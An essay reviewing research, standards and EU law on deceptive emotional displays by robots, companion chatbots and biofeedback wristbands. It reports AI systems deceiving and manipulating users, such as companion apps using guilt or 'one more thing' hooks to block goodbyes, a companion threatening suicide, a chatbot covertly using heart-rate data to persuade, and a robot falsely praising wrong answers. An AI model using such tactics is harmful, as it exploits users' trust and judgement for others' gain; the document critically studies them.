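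People who call a robot's emotions unreal may mean only that the emotions have an artificial source. Coeckelbergh agrees that they do but doubts that this matters to people who enjoy talking with the robot, since people also respond to artificial characters in films and games. Others may mean that the emotions express no inner self. Coeckelbergh replies that the inner self is a fairly recent Western idea and that the demand for authentic emotion is a Romantic one. But someone who doubts that people have a true inner self can still distinguish a real headache from a faked one, and Coeckelbergh's reply doesn't address whether the robot's emotions are real in that sense, which many users want to know.

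Coeckelbergh also addresses the objection that robots pretend to be another kind of entity. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that people have a duty to see the world as it is, but Coeckelbergh doubts that reality and appearance can be neatly separated. The same robot appears as a machine to the engineer in the laboratory and as a companion to its owner at home, and neither view is obviously the true one. A philosopher telling a contented owner that she is deluded may also be as paternalistic as someone giving her the robot for her own good.

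But people who see a companion as a product can predict events better than people who see only a partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recall that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Users who saw only a partner had no reason to expect the change, while anyone who saw a product knew that the company could change it overnight. Telling an owner that a company can change her robot isn't paternalistic either, because she can still choose to keep it.

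Coeckelbergh speculates that people may one day ask only whether a robot's emotional responses suit the situation. For now, he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that people would call deceptive. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) later used stage magic to understand such illusions. The comparison suits a theme park better than a nursing home, where residents may not know that the robot's emotions are an illusion.

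### Whether the machine feels anything

Engineers could try to make a robot's sympathy real by giving it feelings, but Scheutz (2012) explains in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* that both fake and genuine emotions could cause harm. Suppose a robot is helping an old woman out of bed and she winces. If it doesn't react, she may think it doesn't care, which is a reason to give it emotional responses. Fake responses can hurt her if they go wrong, and even if they go right, she may become attached to a machine that can't return the attachment, which leaves her open to exploitation. Genuine emotions would remove that imbalance, but then the machine could suffer.

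Scheutz concludes that developing machines with emotions is the lesser evil. One reason is that emotions provide quick judgements of good and bad, which could help a machine that has no time to calculate the best action.

Beavers and Slattery (2017), in *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, accept that simulated emotion is a "fundamental deception". They argue that people will find it hard to remember that the machine has no such feelings and may not deserve their attachment. But they also say that not all deception is bad, and they consider simulated emotion necessary for machines that make moral decisions and for making clear what an utterance means. "Fine", for example, can express agreement or irritation depending on the tone.

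These arguments support designing machines to respond to emotion and perhaps to vary their tone, but not to claim feelings. For example, the robot by the bed could slow down and gently ask whether to stop. But Beavers and Slattery are right that knowing the truth may not be enough. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study knew his companion was virtual and still felt that she existed.

Calling the emotions simulated also assumes that the system doesn't feel them. Nobody knows for certain whether any current AI system has feelings, and researchers have no agreed test. A language model learns from human writing what a person might say next, so it could produce "I missed you" whether or not it felt anything. It also lacks a body, which plays a large part in human emotion. But if feelings depend on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of, a machine could in principle have them. Scheutz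 imagines someone replacing a brain's neurons one by one with artificial equivalents, and it is hard to say at which neuron the capacity to suffer would disappear. In a 2023 survey cited in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

A company whose chatbot tells users "I love you" is therefore rather like Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about. The same would be true if the company had the chatbot insist that it feels nothing. But some displays are false whichever theory of feeling is correct. One AI companion recommended a restaurant to a lonely traveller and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip with colleagues.

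### A robot that hid people's mistakes

A display of emotion can also give people false information about something other than emotion. Shim and Arkin, in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tested whether a robot could help people by deceiving them about their performance. They recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95, who sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. For each question, participants heard a recorded string of letters that stopped without warning, and had to name the third letter from the end. A small humanoid robot then made a happy or a disappointed gesture. In another round, a screen turned green or red instead.

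Half the participants always received accurate feedback. For the other half, once someone had made more than two mistakes, the robot or screen signalled success even when the answer was wrong. The robot gave this false feedback about twice per person.

The deceived participants reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006). They averaged 5.33 correct answers and the others averaged 6.6, but this difference was not significant. Shim and Arkin interpret the ratings as a sign that the deceived participants were more engaged. But people who reported less effort may have tried less hard because they thought they were doing well.

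The feedback was deceptive because it misinformed participants about their performance, not because the robot appeared happy. The same happy gesture misled nobody after a right answer, and the green screen could mislead people without showing emotion. The robot may still have made the lie more convincing. Participants rated its feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 against 4.02 out of 5), and one described wanting to please it.

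Whether such a lie helps depends on what the person does next. Someone who comes away overestimating her memory may decide she can sort her pills without anyone checking them. The participants were undecided about the ethics. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average rating of 3.24 to the statement that a robot can misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the statement that it should always be honest.

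### A test for manipulation

Observers often find it hard to tell whether a gesture or sentence bypasses or exploits someone's judgement. It helps to ask whose interest the influence serves and whether it would still work if it were explained to the person it affects.

Research on apps has focused on whose interests a design serves. Rauh and colleagues use "dark patterns" to mean any interface that manipulates choices or information to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. Chen and Hiniker propose a narrower category, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, leading them to serve the product's interests instead of their own.

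Whose interests an influence serves doesn't by itself determine whether it is manipulative. An honest advertisement benefits the seller without manipulating anyone, while a falsely calm pulse reading can manipulate a wearer for her own good. The difference is that only the advertisement still gives a person a reason once she knows what is behind it.

"Survive" has to mean more than "still work", however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it. The test is whether the person would accept the influence if she knew how it worked and what it was for. Shim and Arkin's robot was meant to serve the participants' interests, but it does badly on this test. If a participant learned that it looked pleased only to spare her feelings, she would lose her reason for thinking that she had answered correctly.

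Yun and colleagues had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot with goals they didn't know about. Sometimes it pressed them to say more about their feelings, and sometimes it claimed to be bored and changed the subject. When the researchers explained these strategies, some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted by seeing how it worked. Designers therefore can't assume that every user would accept the same influence.

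### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps are a hard test because users often say goodbye before leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. Many companies earn more from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases if the user stays.

The researchers tested how six apps responded to 200 goodbyes each. In each conversation, the language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation,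 produced no such replies.

These rates may overstate the manipulation on apps with many characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a user who chooses a jealous vampire may enjoy it when he refuses to let her go. But when she says goodbye, she often really wants to leave the app, and a reply that keeps her from going to bed affects her real life.

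An experiment tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Another 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
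| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43.0 |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulative replies produced up to 14 times more messages than an ordinary farewell. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the ordinary farewell gave users nothing to answer. An honest question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, might also have kept people typing, but the experiment didn't include one. In 75.4% of 250 conversations where people wrote back, they said again that they were leaving.

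The reasons people stayed are better evidence of manipulation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising "one more thing", and anger explained part of why people replied in every manipulative condition, but enjoyment explained none of it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. It was also the most effective reply and didn't make people more likely to want to leave the app. A company that relies on complaints to find manipulative messages would probably miss it.

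A chatbot that hints it has more to tell a user clearly fails the test if it has nothing to tell. The extra minutes benefit the company without being any more enjoyable for the user, and she would stop being curious if she learned that the hint was there only to keep her. If the app really had a reminder about her doctor's appointment, she would still want to hear it after learning why the hint was there. "I need you" is harder to excuse because it asks her to take care of a need that the company has no good reason to think exists.

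Chen and Hiniker's interviews with 16 young adults include extreme examples of such appeals. One woman's companion, a character that another user had based on a book, threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. She knew the character wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman's companion would act angry during arguments and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more.

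The interviews can't show how common this is because they had so few participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships. Neither study establishes that designers wrote these lines on purpose, since a model can learn possessive language in training. That affects how much the company is to blame, but the message is just as bad for the reader. Chen and Hiniker recommend letting users end the relationship without resistance, and Flourish's replies suggest that an app can do this. Some laws also restrict manipulative techniques like these.

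### True signals used in secret

A chatbot can also influence people by secretly using true information about their bodies, without displaying any false feeling. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In four conversations of six to eight minutes, a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, argued against their opinions on topics such as education and social media.

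In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants had one conversation with sensing and one without. The researchers then told them about the sensing, and they had one more of each.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. (Three conversations didn't count because the participant had started out neutral.)

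The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. Turning off the sensing removed both the instructions and the data, so either could have caused the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when sensing was on, and may have been more persuasive simply because it sounded more confident. A sham condition, with the same instructions but another person's readings, would show whether the participant's own readings mattered.

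After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. But the revelation always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed. The study found no clear sign that sensing changed opinions any less once people knew about it. If this result holds up, disclosure may lead people to rate a chatbot as less persuasive without reducing its influence on them. One participant who knew about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

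*Robot Betrayal*, by the philosopher John Danaher, distinguishes superficial state deception, in which a robot seems to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, from hidden state deception, in which it conceals one that it has. Danaher considers the hidden kind more worrying and compares it to betrayal. The user of a companion app can at least see the words "I missed you" and doubt them, but participants wearing the headset had no reason to doubt that the chatbot was responding only to what they said.

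Using bodily data in this way isn't always manipulative. A speaker might ask a coaching program to monitor her pulse and slow down when she is tense, and she would be happy with an explanation of what it was doing. A shop that used the same readings to make an offer when she was least able to refuse would be exploiting her judgement, even if the readings were accurate and everything it said about the product were true.

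Wei and colleagues recommend a constant indicator that shows when a chatbot is using bodily data, a log that outsiders can check, and a way to turn the adaptation off without losing the service. The off switch must remove the adaptation instructions as well as the data, or the chatbot might keep guessing the user's feelings and adjusting its arguments to them.

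## What happens to trust when users find out

A common objection to false feedback is that people who discover it will stop trusting the device. Providers can answer that people rarely notice a harmless deception, or that they forgive it when they do.

Users who learn they were shown false information may lose trust in one thing but not another, though both sides tend to treat trust as a single thing. Suppose a woman learns that her wristband has been tapping a slower pulse than her own. She may doubt the band, the company that made it, other companies' bands, or her own impression that she has been calmer this year. She could forgive the company and still distrust the band, or keep wearing the band and never buy from the company again.

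### A companion that got the player's body wrong

Lin and colleagues reviewed 82 virtual- and augmented-reality systems and found only five that deliberately falsified bodily data, so few users can describe how finding out affected their trust. One user of these systems noticed that the feedback was wrong and said, "I didn't listen to him at all afterwards".

*Perceived Empathy in Mixed Reality* (Chang et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 people played a shooting game with three virtual companions. One never mentioned the player's bodily state, and one commented on it accurately. The third was only sometimes right, and might say that the player's skin conductance was rising when it was falling. Players gave the accurate companion the highest ratings for empathy and trust. The unreliable one scored higher than the one that ignored their bodies, but players liked it least as a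 companion.

The players' choice of companion is probably a better guide than the ratings to which product people would keep using. Their choice suggests that no comments are better than unreliable ones, whereas a company that relied on the ratings alone would conclude the opposite.

The player who stopped listening complained that the feedback was wrong but didn't accuse anyone of lying. A faulty sensor might have had the same effect. The remark is therefore evidence about trust in the device, but not about what the player thought of the researchers who had programmed the errors.

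There is also evidence that people don't notice. Lin and colleagues report that most participants in a study of false heartbeat sounds noticed only the most extreme changes. But failing to notice a deception isn't the same as forgiving it. The user still trusts a device that doesn't deserve it, and over a year of wearing a wristband she has many more chances to discover the deception than a player has in a few minutes. This might happen when a nurse takes her pulse by hand or when she holds the heart-rate sensor on a treadmill.

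### A robot that reached for the wrong bottle

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) measured trust before and after a robot arm deceived people. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the arm would grab, and take it first. In two practice rounds, the arm moved straight to its bottle. In the next round, it moved as if to take one bottle and then took the other.

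Players trusted the robot significantly less afterwards (p < 0.01) but thought it was a better opponent. Seven of them believed the trick was intentional. Three made excuses for the robot, such as that it had to stretch its arm out, and two thought a programmer had scripted the movement by hand. Trust seemed to fall further among those who saw the trick as intentional, but groups of seven and five are too small to confirm this.

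One player who thought the trick was intentional trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but trusted it less, because they now knew it could trick them. So people can lose trust in a deceiver without feeling wronged.

The researchers then tested what happens when a robot deceives people repeatedly. Fifty-one people watched a simulated robot make six movements and guessed its target halfway through each one. One version always headed for the wrong target at first. It fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth, because anyone who has spotted the pattern can pick the other target. Another version kept its movements ambiguous and fooled people about half the time.

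The version of the robot that mixed honest and misleading movements fooled people most often overall. Its honest movements maintained people's trust, which made the misleading ones effective, and people still tended to believe it in the sixth round. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds people would come to believe such a robot only half the time.

Users who find out that feedback is sometimes false may still be unable to correct for it. A wearer who discovers that her display always reads 20% low can work out that a reading of 96 means 120. If the display is usually right, she can't tell which readings to correct.

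### Which lies people accept

People may also forgive a deception more readily if they think it was justified. For *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three online surveys asking Americans about several well-meant deceptions. Each survey went to 100 people, and the researchers kept 86, 82 and 78 sets of answers. One of the researchers was Ronald Arkin, whose robot hid pill-sorters' mistakes from them.

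| Deception | Accepted from a person | Accepted from a robot (text) | Accepted from a robot (text and video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely encouraging a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Letting an older adult win a board game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Letting a child win a board game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

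The percentages are shares of all answers, not of people, because each respondent judged several versions of a scenario. Most answers rejected deception when someone could be badly hurt. In three of the four results from the games, about half of the answers accepted a robot's deception.

People were sometimes more willing to deceive a child than an older adult, but this may have more to do with the task than with age. When the learner was calm and doing well, 24 people in the first robot survey would deceive only the child, and five would deceive only the older adult. The other two surveys had a similar pattern. In these surveys, the child was learning to swim while the adult was sorting pills. In the board games, where both faced the same task, age rarely made a significant difference.

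The subject of the lie may matter too. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Gillham, 2024) reports a survey in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. A false pulse reading resembles both lies. The company may want to spare the wearer worry, but it also misleads her about what the band is doing, because she thinks it is reporting a measurement.

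Like the people surveyed about voice filters, these respondents judged a deception they knew about from the start, so their answers are only indirect evidence about trust.

### Whether an apology repairs the damage

Most research on repairing trust in robots concerns honest errors, and even there the results are mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it made things worse. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes a comparison of apologies, denials, explanations and promises, none of which fully restored people's trust after three mistakes.

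*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants felt better about a robot after it apologised, but the apology only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct the problem than about how it expressed itself.

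*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier work that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective ways to repair trust, and that specific explanations work better than generic ones. A wristband company could therefore tell customers exactly which readings it had falsified and supply the true ones, instead of issuing a general statement about trust.

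Trust is harder to repair after a deliberate deception than after a mistake. In an experiment with human partners, people forgave an honest mistake when the partner promised to do better, but they did not forgive an intentional deception. The same seems to be true of robots. Melo Cruz and colleagues review earlier experiments, including two by Kantwon Rogers and colleagues in which robots apologised after lying. In most of these experiments, people who knew a robot had deceived them thought worse of it, trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. A study of a deceptive robot referee in a multiplayer game was an exception.

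One reason may be that a lie, unlike a mistake, casts doubt on someone's integrity rather than on a machine's competence. *I don't believe you* (2019) reports an experiment in which a robot broke a promise to 82 participants. The researchers presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, and the robot then either apologised or denied it. Participants were more likely to retaliate when the robot denied a failure of integrity. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), the same research found that an apology can help when people blame the failure on incompetence.

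If customers discover that their bands tap a false pulse, the company has an incentive to lie again. It could blame a calibration fault and apologise for it, and customers might well forgive that. But the company would be using a second deception to repair trust in its honesty, and it would have much more to explain if an employee published the design documents.

Promising to stop falsifying readings is also risky. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as violations accumulated, and in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had tried a simpler repair. A company should therefore make this promise only once it has removed the software that falsifies the readings.

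If the company publishes its code and an outside laboratory confirms that the band's taps now follow the wearer's heartbeat, customers have good reason to trust the band again. Even after a sincere apology, they have less reason to trust the managers, who may have changed course only because someone caught them.

### Suspicion of other studies and other devices

Deception can also harm other researchers' work. Collins (2025) explains in *The AI that wasn't* that experimental economists avoid it partly because it may make people suspicious in the next researcher's study, and that some economics journals reject deceptive experiments without sending them to reviewers. The danger is greater now that many experiments recruit from the same online pools, whose members complete one study after another.

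Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers have no such ban. In one example Collins gives, researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, when its accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data.

Participants could hardly have discovered this themselves. They saw 15 practice trials, which the researchers had picked so that the model would be right about 85% of the time. Even with trials picked at random, an 85% accurate model would average about 12.8 correct answers and a 70.8% accurate one about 10.6, and either could easily get 12 right.

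If participants seldom detect a lie on their own, many will learn of it from the debriefing, which corrects their false belief but also shows them that researchers lie. That is no reason to skip the debriefing, since participants would then keep the false belief, but an honest debriefing doesn't remove the economists' worry.

Collins sets out the reasoning but does not measure how far suspicion spreads or how long it lasts. In one experiment that Melo Cruz and colleagues cite, people lost trust in a robot merely because it suggested that it could lie, although they never saw whether it did. The experiment does not show whether people become suspicious of other robots too, but it suggests that a notice such as "some heartbeats will not match yours" reduces trust. However, the general warning in Martin and Katz's pain experiment left the placebo effect intact, so a warning does not always change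 how people respond.

Some members of the public expect suspicion to spread. In the first robot survey, a third of the people who opposed any deception of the child at the pool said the child might come to distrust robots or teachers. Among those who opposed any deception in the pill-sorting scenario, only 4.9% mentioned distrust of robots in general, mostly because they were more worried that someone would take the wrong pills. These are predictions about other people, though, and respondents can be wrong about how a child will react.

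A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether suspicion spreads and lasts. Researchers could give two groups wristbands for a week, showing one group their true pulse and the other a false one, and then explain the difference. A month later, a different team could lend everyone an accurate wristband of another brand and record how often they acted on its readings. If the group that had seen a false pulse did so less often, their suspicion would have lasted the month and extended to the new device.

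If distrust does spread, honest band makers lose customers through no fault of their own. They can't easily win those customers back by advertising their bands' accuracy, because a buyer who can't check her pulse can't tell whether the claim is true.

### Doubts about one's own body

The woman whose band tapped a slow pulse may have told her sister that she no longer minds speaking in public. When she learns that the pulse was false, it's still true that she felt calm, but she no longer has evidence that her heart was beating slowly.

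A user who learns that her band showed false readings for a year might pay more attention to how her body feels, which could do her good. Or she might trust her own senses less, reasoning that in all that time she never felt the readings were wrong. The experiment in which men counted their heartbeats less accurately after slow false feedback gives some reason to fear the second outcome, but it measured accuracy, not confidence, and didn't test the effect of learning the truth. Researchers could ask wearers to count their heartbeats and say how sure they are, before and after a debriefing.

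### One false reading in ten

A company might try to limit the damage by lying rarely. Suppose its wristband shows one false reading in ten, and the company doesn't tell the wearer which. How much of the benefit she keeps depends on which readings are false, so it may not be nine tenths, even though nine readings in ten are true.

Suppose a woman wearing a pulse-tracking band takes 1,000 readings while sitting still. Her pulse is fast in 120 of them, usually because of nerves or coffee, but in ten because of an abnormal rhythm that a doctor should check. The sensor never errs, but the band falsifies 100 of the readings.

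| What the band does | Fast readings she sees | Calm readings that hide a fast pulse | Abnormal-rhythm readings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the truth | 120 | 0 of 880 | 0 of 10 |
| Shows a calm pulse at random moments | 108 | 12 of 892 | 1 of 10 |
| Shows a calm pulse only when hers is fast | 20 | 100 of 980 | About 8 of 10 |
| Shows a fast pulse at random moments | 208 | 0 of 792 | 0 of 10 |

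Fabricated calm readings shown at random mislead the user least, but they are also of little use to the company, since most of them replace a reading that was already calm. A band meant to soothe people would falsify readings when the heart is racing. Nine in ten of its readings would still be accurate, but it would hide most of the high readings, which are the ones that matter.

Random false fast heart-rate readings make the true warnings less useful, even though they don't hide any of them. With a band that shows only real readings, one fast reading in 12 comes from an abnormal rhythm. With a band that adds random ones, it is about one in 21. After a few pointless visits to the doctor, a user may start ignoring fast readings altogether.

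The loss is greatest when she already suspects something is wrong. Suppose she feels a flutter in her chest, and her pulse is fast on half of such occasions. The band shows a calm reading. If the band is always accurate, her pulse is calm. If it shows false calm readings at random, there is still a 9% chance that her pulse is fast. If it shows them only when her heart is racing, the chance is 45%, barely below the 50% before she looked.

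She could take another reading. This works well with the random band, which has only a 1 in 100 chance of hiding a fast pulse twice in a row. With the band that targets fast pulses, the chance is about 69%, because whatever triggered the first false reading is still present.

She suffers this loss whether or not she discovers the deception. Until she finds out, she believes the calm reading and may stay home when she should see a doctor. Once she knows, she has to doubt the true readings too, and being told that "90% of readings are accurate" won't help her decide whether to trust the current one. The company could restore the value of past readings by marking the false ones in her records, but that correction would come too late for the evening she felt the flutter, when she needed to know immediately.

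## What professional standards and the law allow

A wearer who can't tell which of her readings are false depends on other people to stop the company from falsifying them. Engineers have written rules about deceptive machines, and several kinds of law also apply, though legislators wrote most of that law for other products.

### The engineers' conditions

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published recommendations on AI and robotics in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). The book's chapter on affective computing sets two conditions for deception. The deception should benefit the person deceived, as it might in search and rescue or in the care of children and old people, and not "the agent itself". The designer must also give a reasonable justification, which an outside authority, such as a licensing body or regulator, should certify.

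The condition about benefit does not cover the company that makes a wristband, which gains from a lie even though the device does not. The examples are also unusual. A panicking disaster victim has no time to discuss whether to be misled, and a small child may not understand the question, but a student who dreads seminars has weeks to decide.

Nobody appears to offer the certification that the recommendation calls for. The IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, assesses AI systems for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, but not for whether any deception is justified. Research ethics committees review deceptive studies in advance, but not products. A company that strictly followed the recommendation could not sell a deceptive wristband today, though nothing requires companies to follow it.

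A 2017 draft of the chapter, the IEEE's *Affective Computing*, differed on three points.

| 2017 draft | 2019 edition |
|---|---|
| Deception "is acceptable" if it benefits the person deceived | It "may be acceptable" |
| An outside authority must approve the justification | An outside authority should certify it |
| Users must opt in and know in what context the system may deceive them | No such condition |

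The committee became more cautious about the benefits of deception but dropped the only condition that gave the deceived person a say. Oddly, the 2019 chapter is much stricter about nudges (subtle attempts to steer behaviour) than about deception. Under the chapter, systems should nudge people only with their explicit consent, and should keep logs so that people can find out who nudged them, how and why. Showing a speaker a false pulse to calm her is a nudge as well as a deception, so a designer who follows the whole chapter must still get her explicit consent first.

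Ronald Arkin, whose robot hid people's mistakes as they sorted pills, co-founded the committee. He wrote or co-wrote all four works on deception that the 2019 edition recommends, which may explain the edition's emphasis on rescue and care.

The IEEE (2024) published a formal standard, IEEE 7014, on machines that imitate empathy. Its stated scope is technology that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotional and cognitive states, which includes stress trackers and affectionate chatbots.

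The standard deals mainly with bodily signals, such as facial expressions. With *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (2024), Bakir and McStay helped to prepare an extension of it to chatbots and other general-purpose AI. They accept some deception, for instance to entertain people who know about it, but recommend that a system should not pretend to have mental states or claim experiences in the first person. Their test is whether the deception has real-world consequences or might confuse people about what the system is or what it tells them. A false pulse fails that test, and a chatbot that says "I missed you" directly violates the recommendation. But they also say that designers may balance honesty against a better user experience, and a company that makes AI companions would surely try to use that.

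The IEEE (2026) published the extension, IEEE 7014.1, in June. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises its 29 recommendations, which about 70 people drew up over 18 months. Under these voluntary recommendations, companies should be open about a machine's nature and limits, avoid manipulation and "engagement tricks", and back their claims with evidence. Unlike the 2019 chapter, the summary makes no exception for lies that help the user.

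### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's binding AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive AI systems. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

The ban covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their outputs. A band that taps at a fixed 60 beats a minute, regardless of the wearer's heart rate, infers nothing, so this simplest form of false feedback probably falls outside the ban. A band that learned when its wearer was nervous and used that to decide when to tap would be much more likely to count as an AI system. An AI system breaks the ban only if four further elements are all present.

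#### A manipulative or deceptive technique

The ban covers only systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A false reading easily qualifies as deceptive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even if the company doesn't intend the manipulation. A company therefore can't excuse a chatbot's guilt trips by saying that the model picked them up in training.

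#### A material distortion of behaviour

Article 5 applies only if a technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour or has that effect, so it does not cover lies that change only what people feel or believe. For example, a company that misleads a woman about her own body, making her feel calmer than she has reason to, does not break Article 5 if she does nothing differently.

#### An impaired decision

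To be prohibited, a system must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to decide something they would not otherwise have decided. A woman makes such a decision if she feels a flutter in her chest but cancels her doctor's appointment because her band gives her a false pulse of 60 beats per minute.

#### Significant harm

The decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Most false feedback doesn't meet this condition, so the ban doesn't cover it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind the courts, count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. They also consider how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are. One example of a potentially harmful system is a companion app that uses emotional cues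 to make people dependent on it.

Article 5 permits, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may cause its users some stress, but the Commission doesn't consider that significant harm. On Korsgaard's account, secretly steering smokers is wrong even if their health improves, because they can't assent to an influence they can't perceive. Article 5 is much closer to consequentialism, since it allows hidden influence that doesn't cause significant harm.

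A law clinic at Sciences Po, working with the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's report on the tests, *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), finds that Article 5 has limited use against companion apps, partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines do include psychological harm, so the obstacle may be proving it. If a lonely man grew dependent on a chatbot over two years, it would be hard to show how much of his isolation came from the chatbot's farewells.

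#### Research and treatment

Laboratory experiments with false heartbeats are mostly outside the EU AI Act, which leaves researchers' ethics codes to govern them. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't cover research, development or testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in the real world.

The Act's preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that meets medical standards such as explicit consent. This might cover the rehabilitation robot that showed a patient 9 degrees of movement when he had moved his arm 10. But the preamble doesn't specify whether he must consent to the false display or only to the exercises, and the moral argument depends on that distinction.

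### What companies must disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must tell users they are talking to AI. Organisations that use emotion recognition must notify the people whose emotions it analyses. In Europe, a call centre whose software detects anger in callers' voices would have to tell them, and so would a company whose chatbot judges users' moods from their heart rate and pupil size.

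These transparency duties don't require claims about emotions to be accurate. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* states that Article 50 "does not restrict what AI can be used for". A company can disclose that its watch infers stress and still label every quick pulse "stressed". A companion chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still claim that it was lonely all weekend.

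The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, and high-risk systems must be suitably accurate and come with a statement of how accurate they are. These requirements would help users decide whether to believe a stress score. But Xinhua reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems now won't apply until December 2027. A smartwatch maker might also argue that the rules don't cover stress scores because stress is a physical state, as fatigue is under the Act, rather than an emotion.

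### Older laws on false claims and medical devices

Consumer law is often stricter about false readings than the AI Act. In the European Union, a company may not give false information about a product's main characteristics if this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about the product that she would not otherwise make. This applies even if the product contains no AI, and even if the false information causes her no significant harm or benefits her.

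In 2016, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission acted against Aura Labs, which had marketed its Instant Blood Pressure phone app as a substitute for an arm cuff. Doctors who tested the app that year found that it missed high blood pressure in more than three-quarters of the people who had it. The commission only needed to show that the company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, not that the company knew the readings were wrong. The same law could therefore apply to a company that sells a stress score it has never checked.

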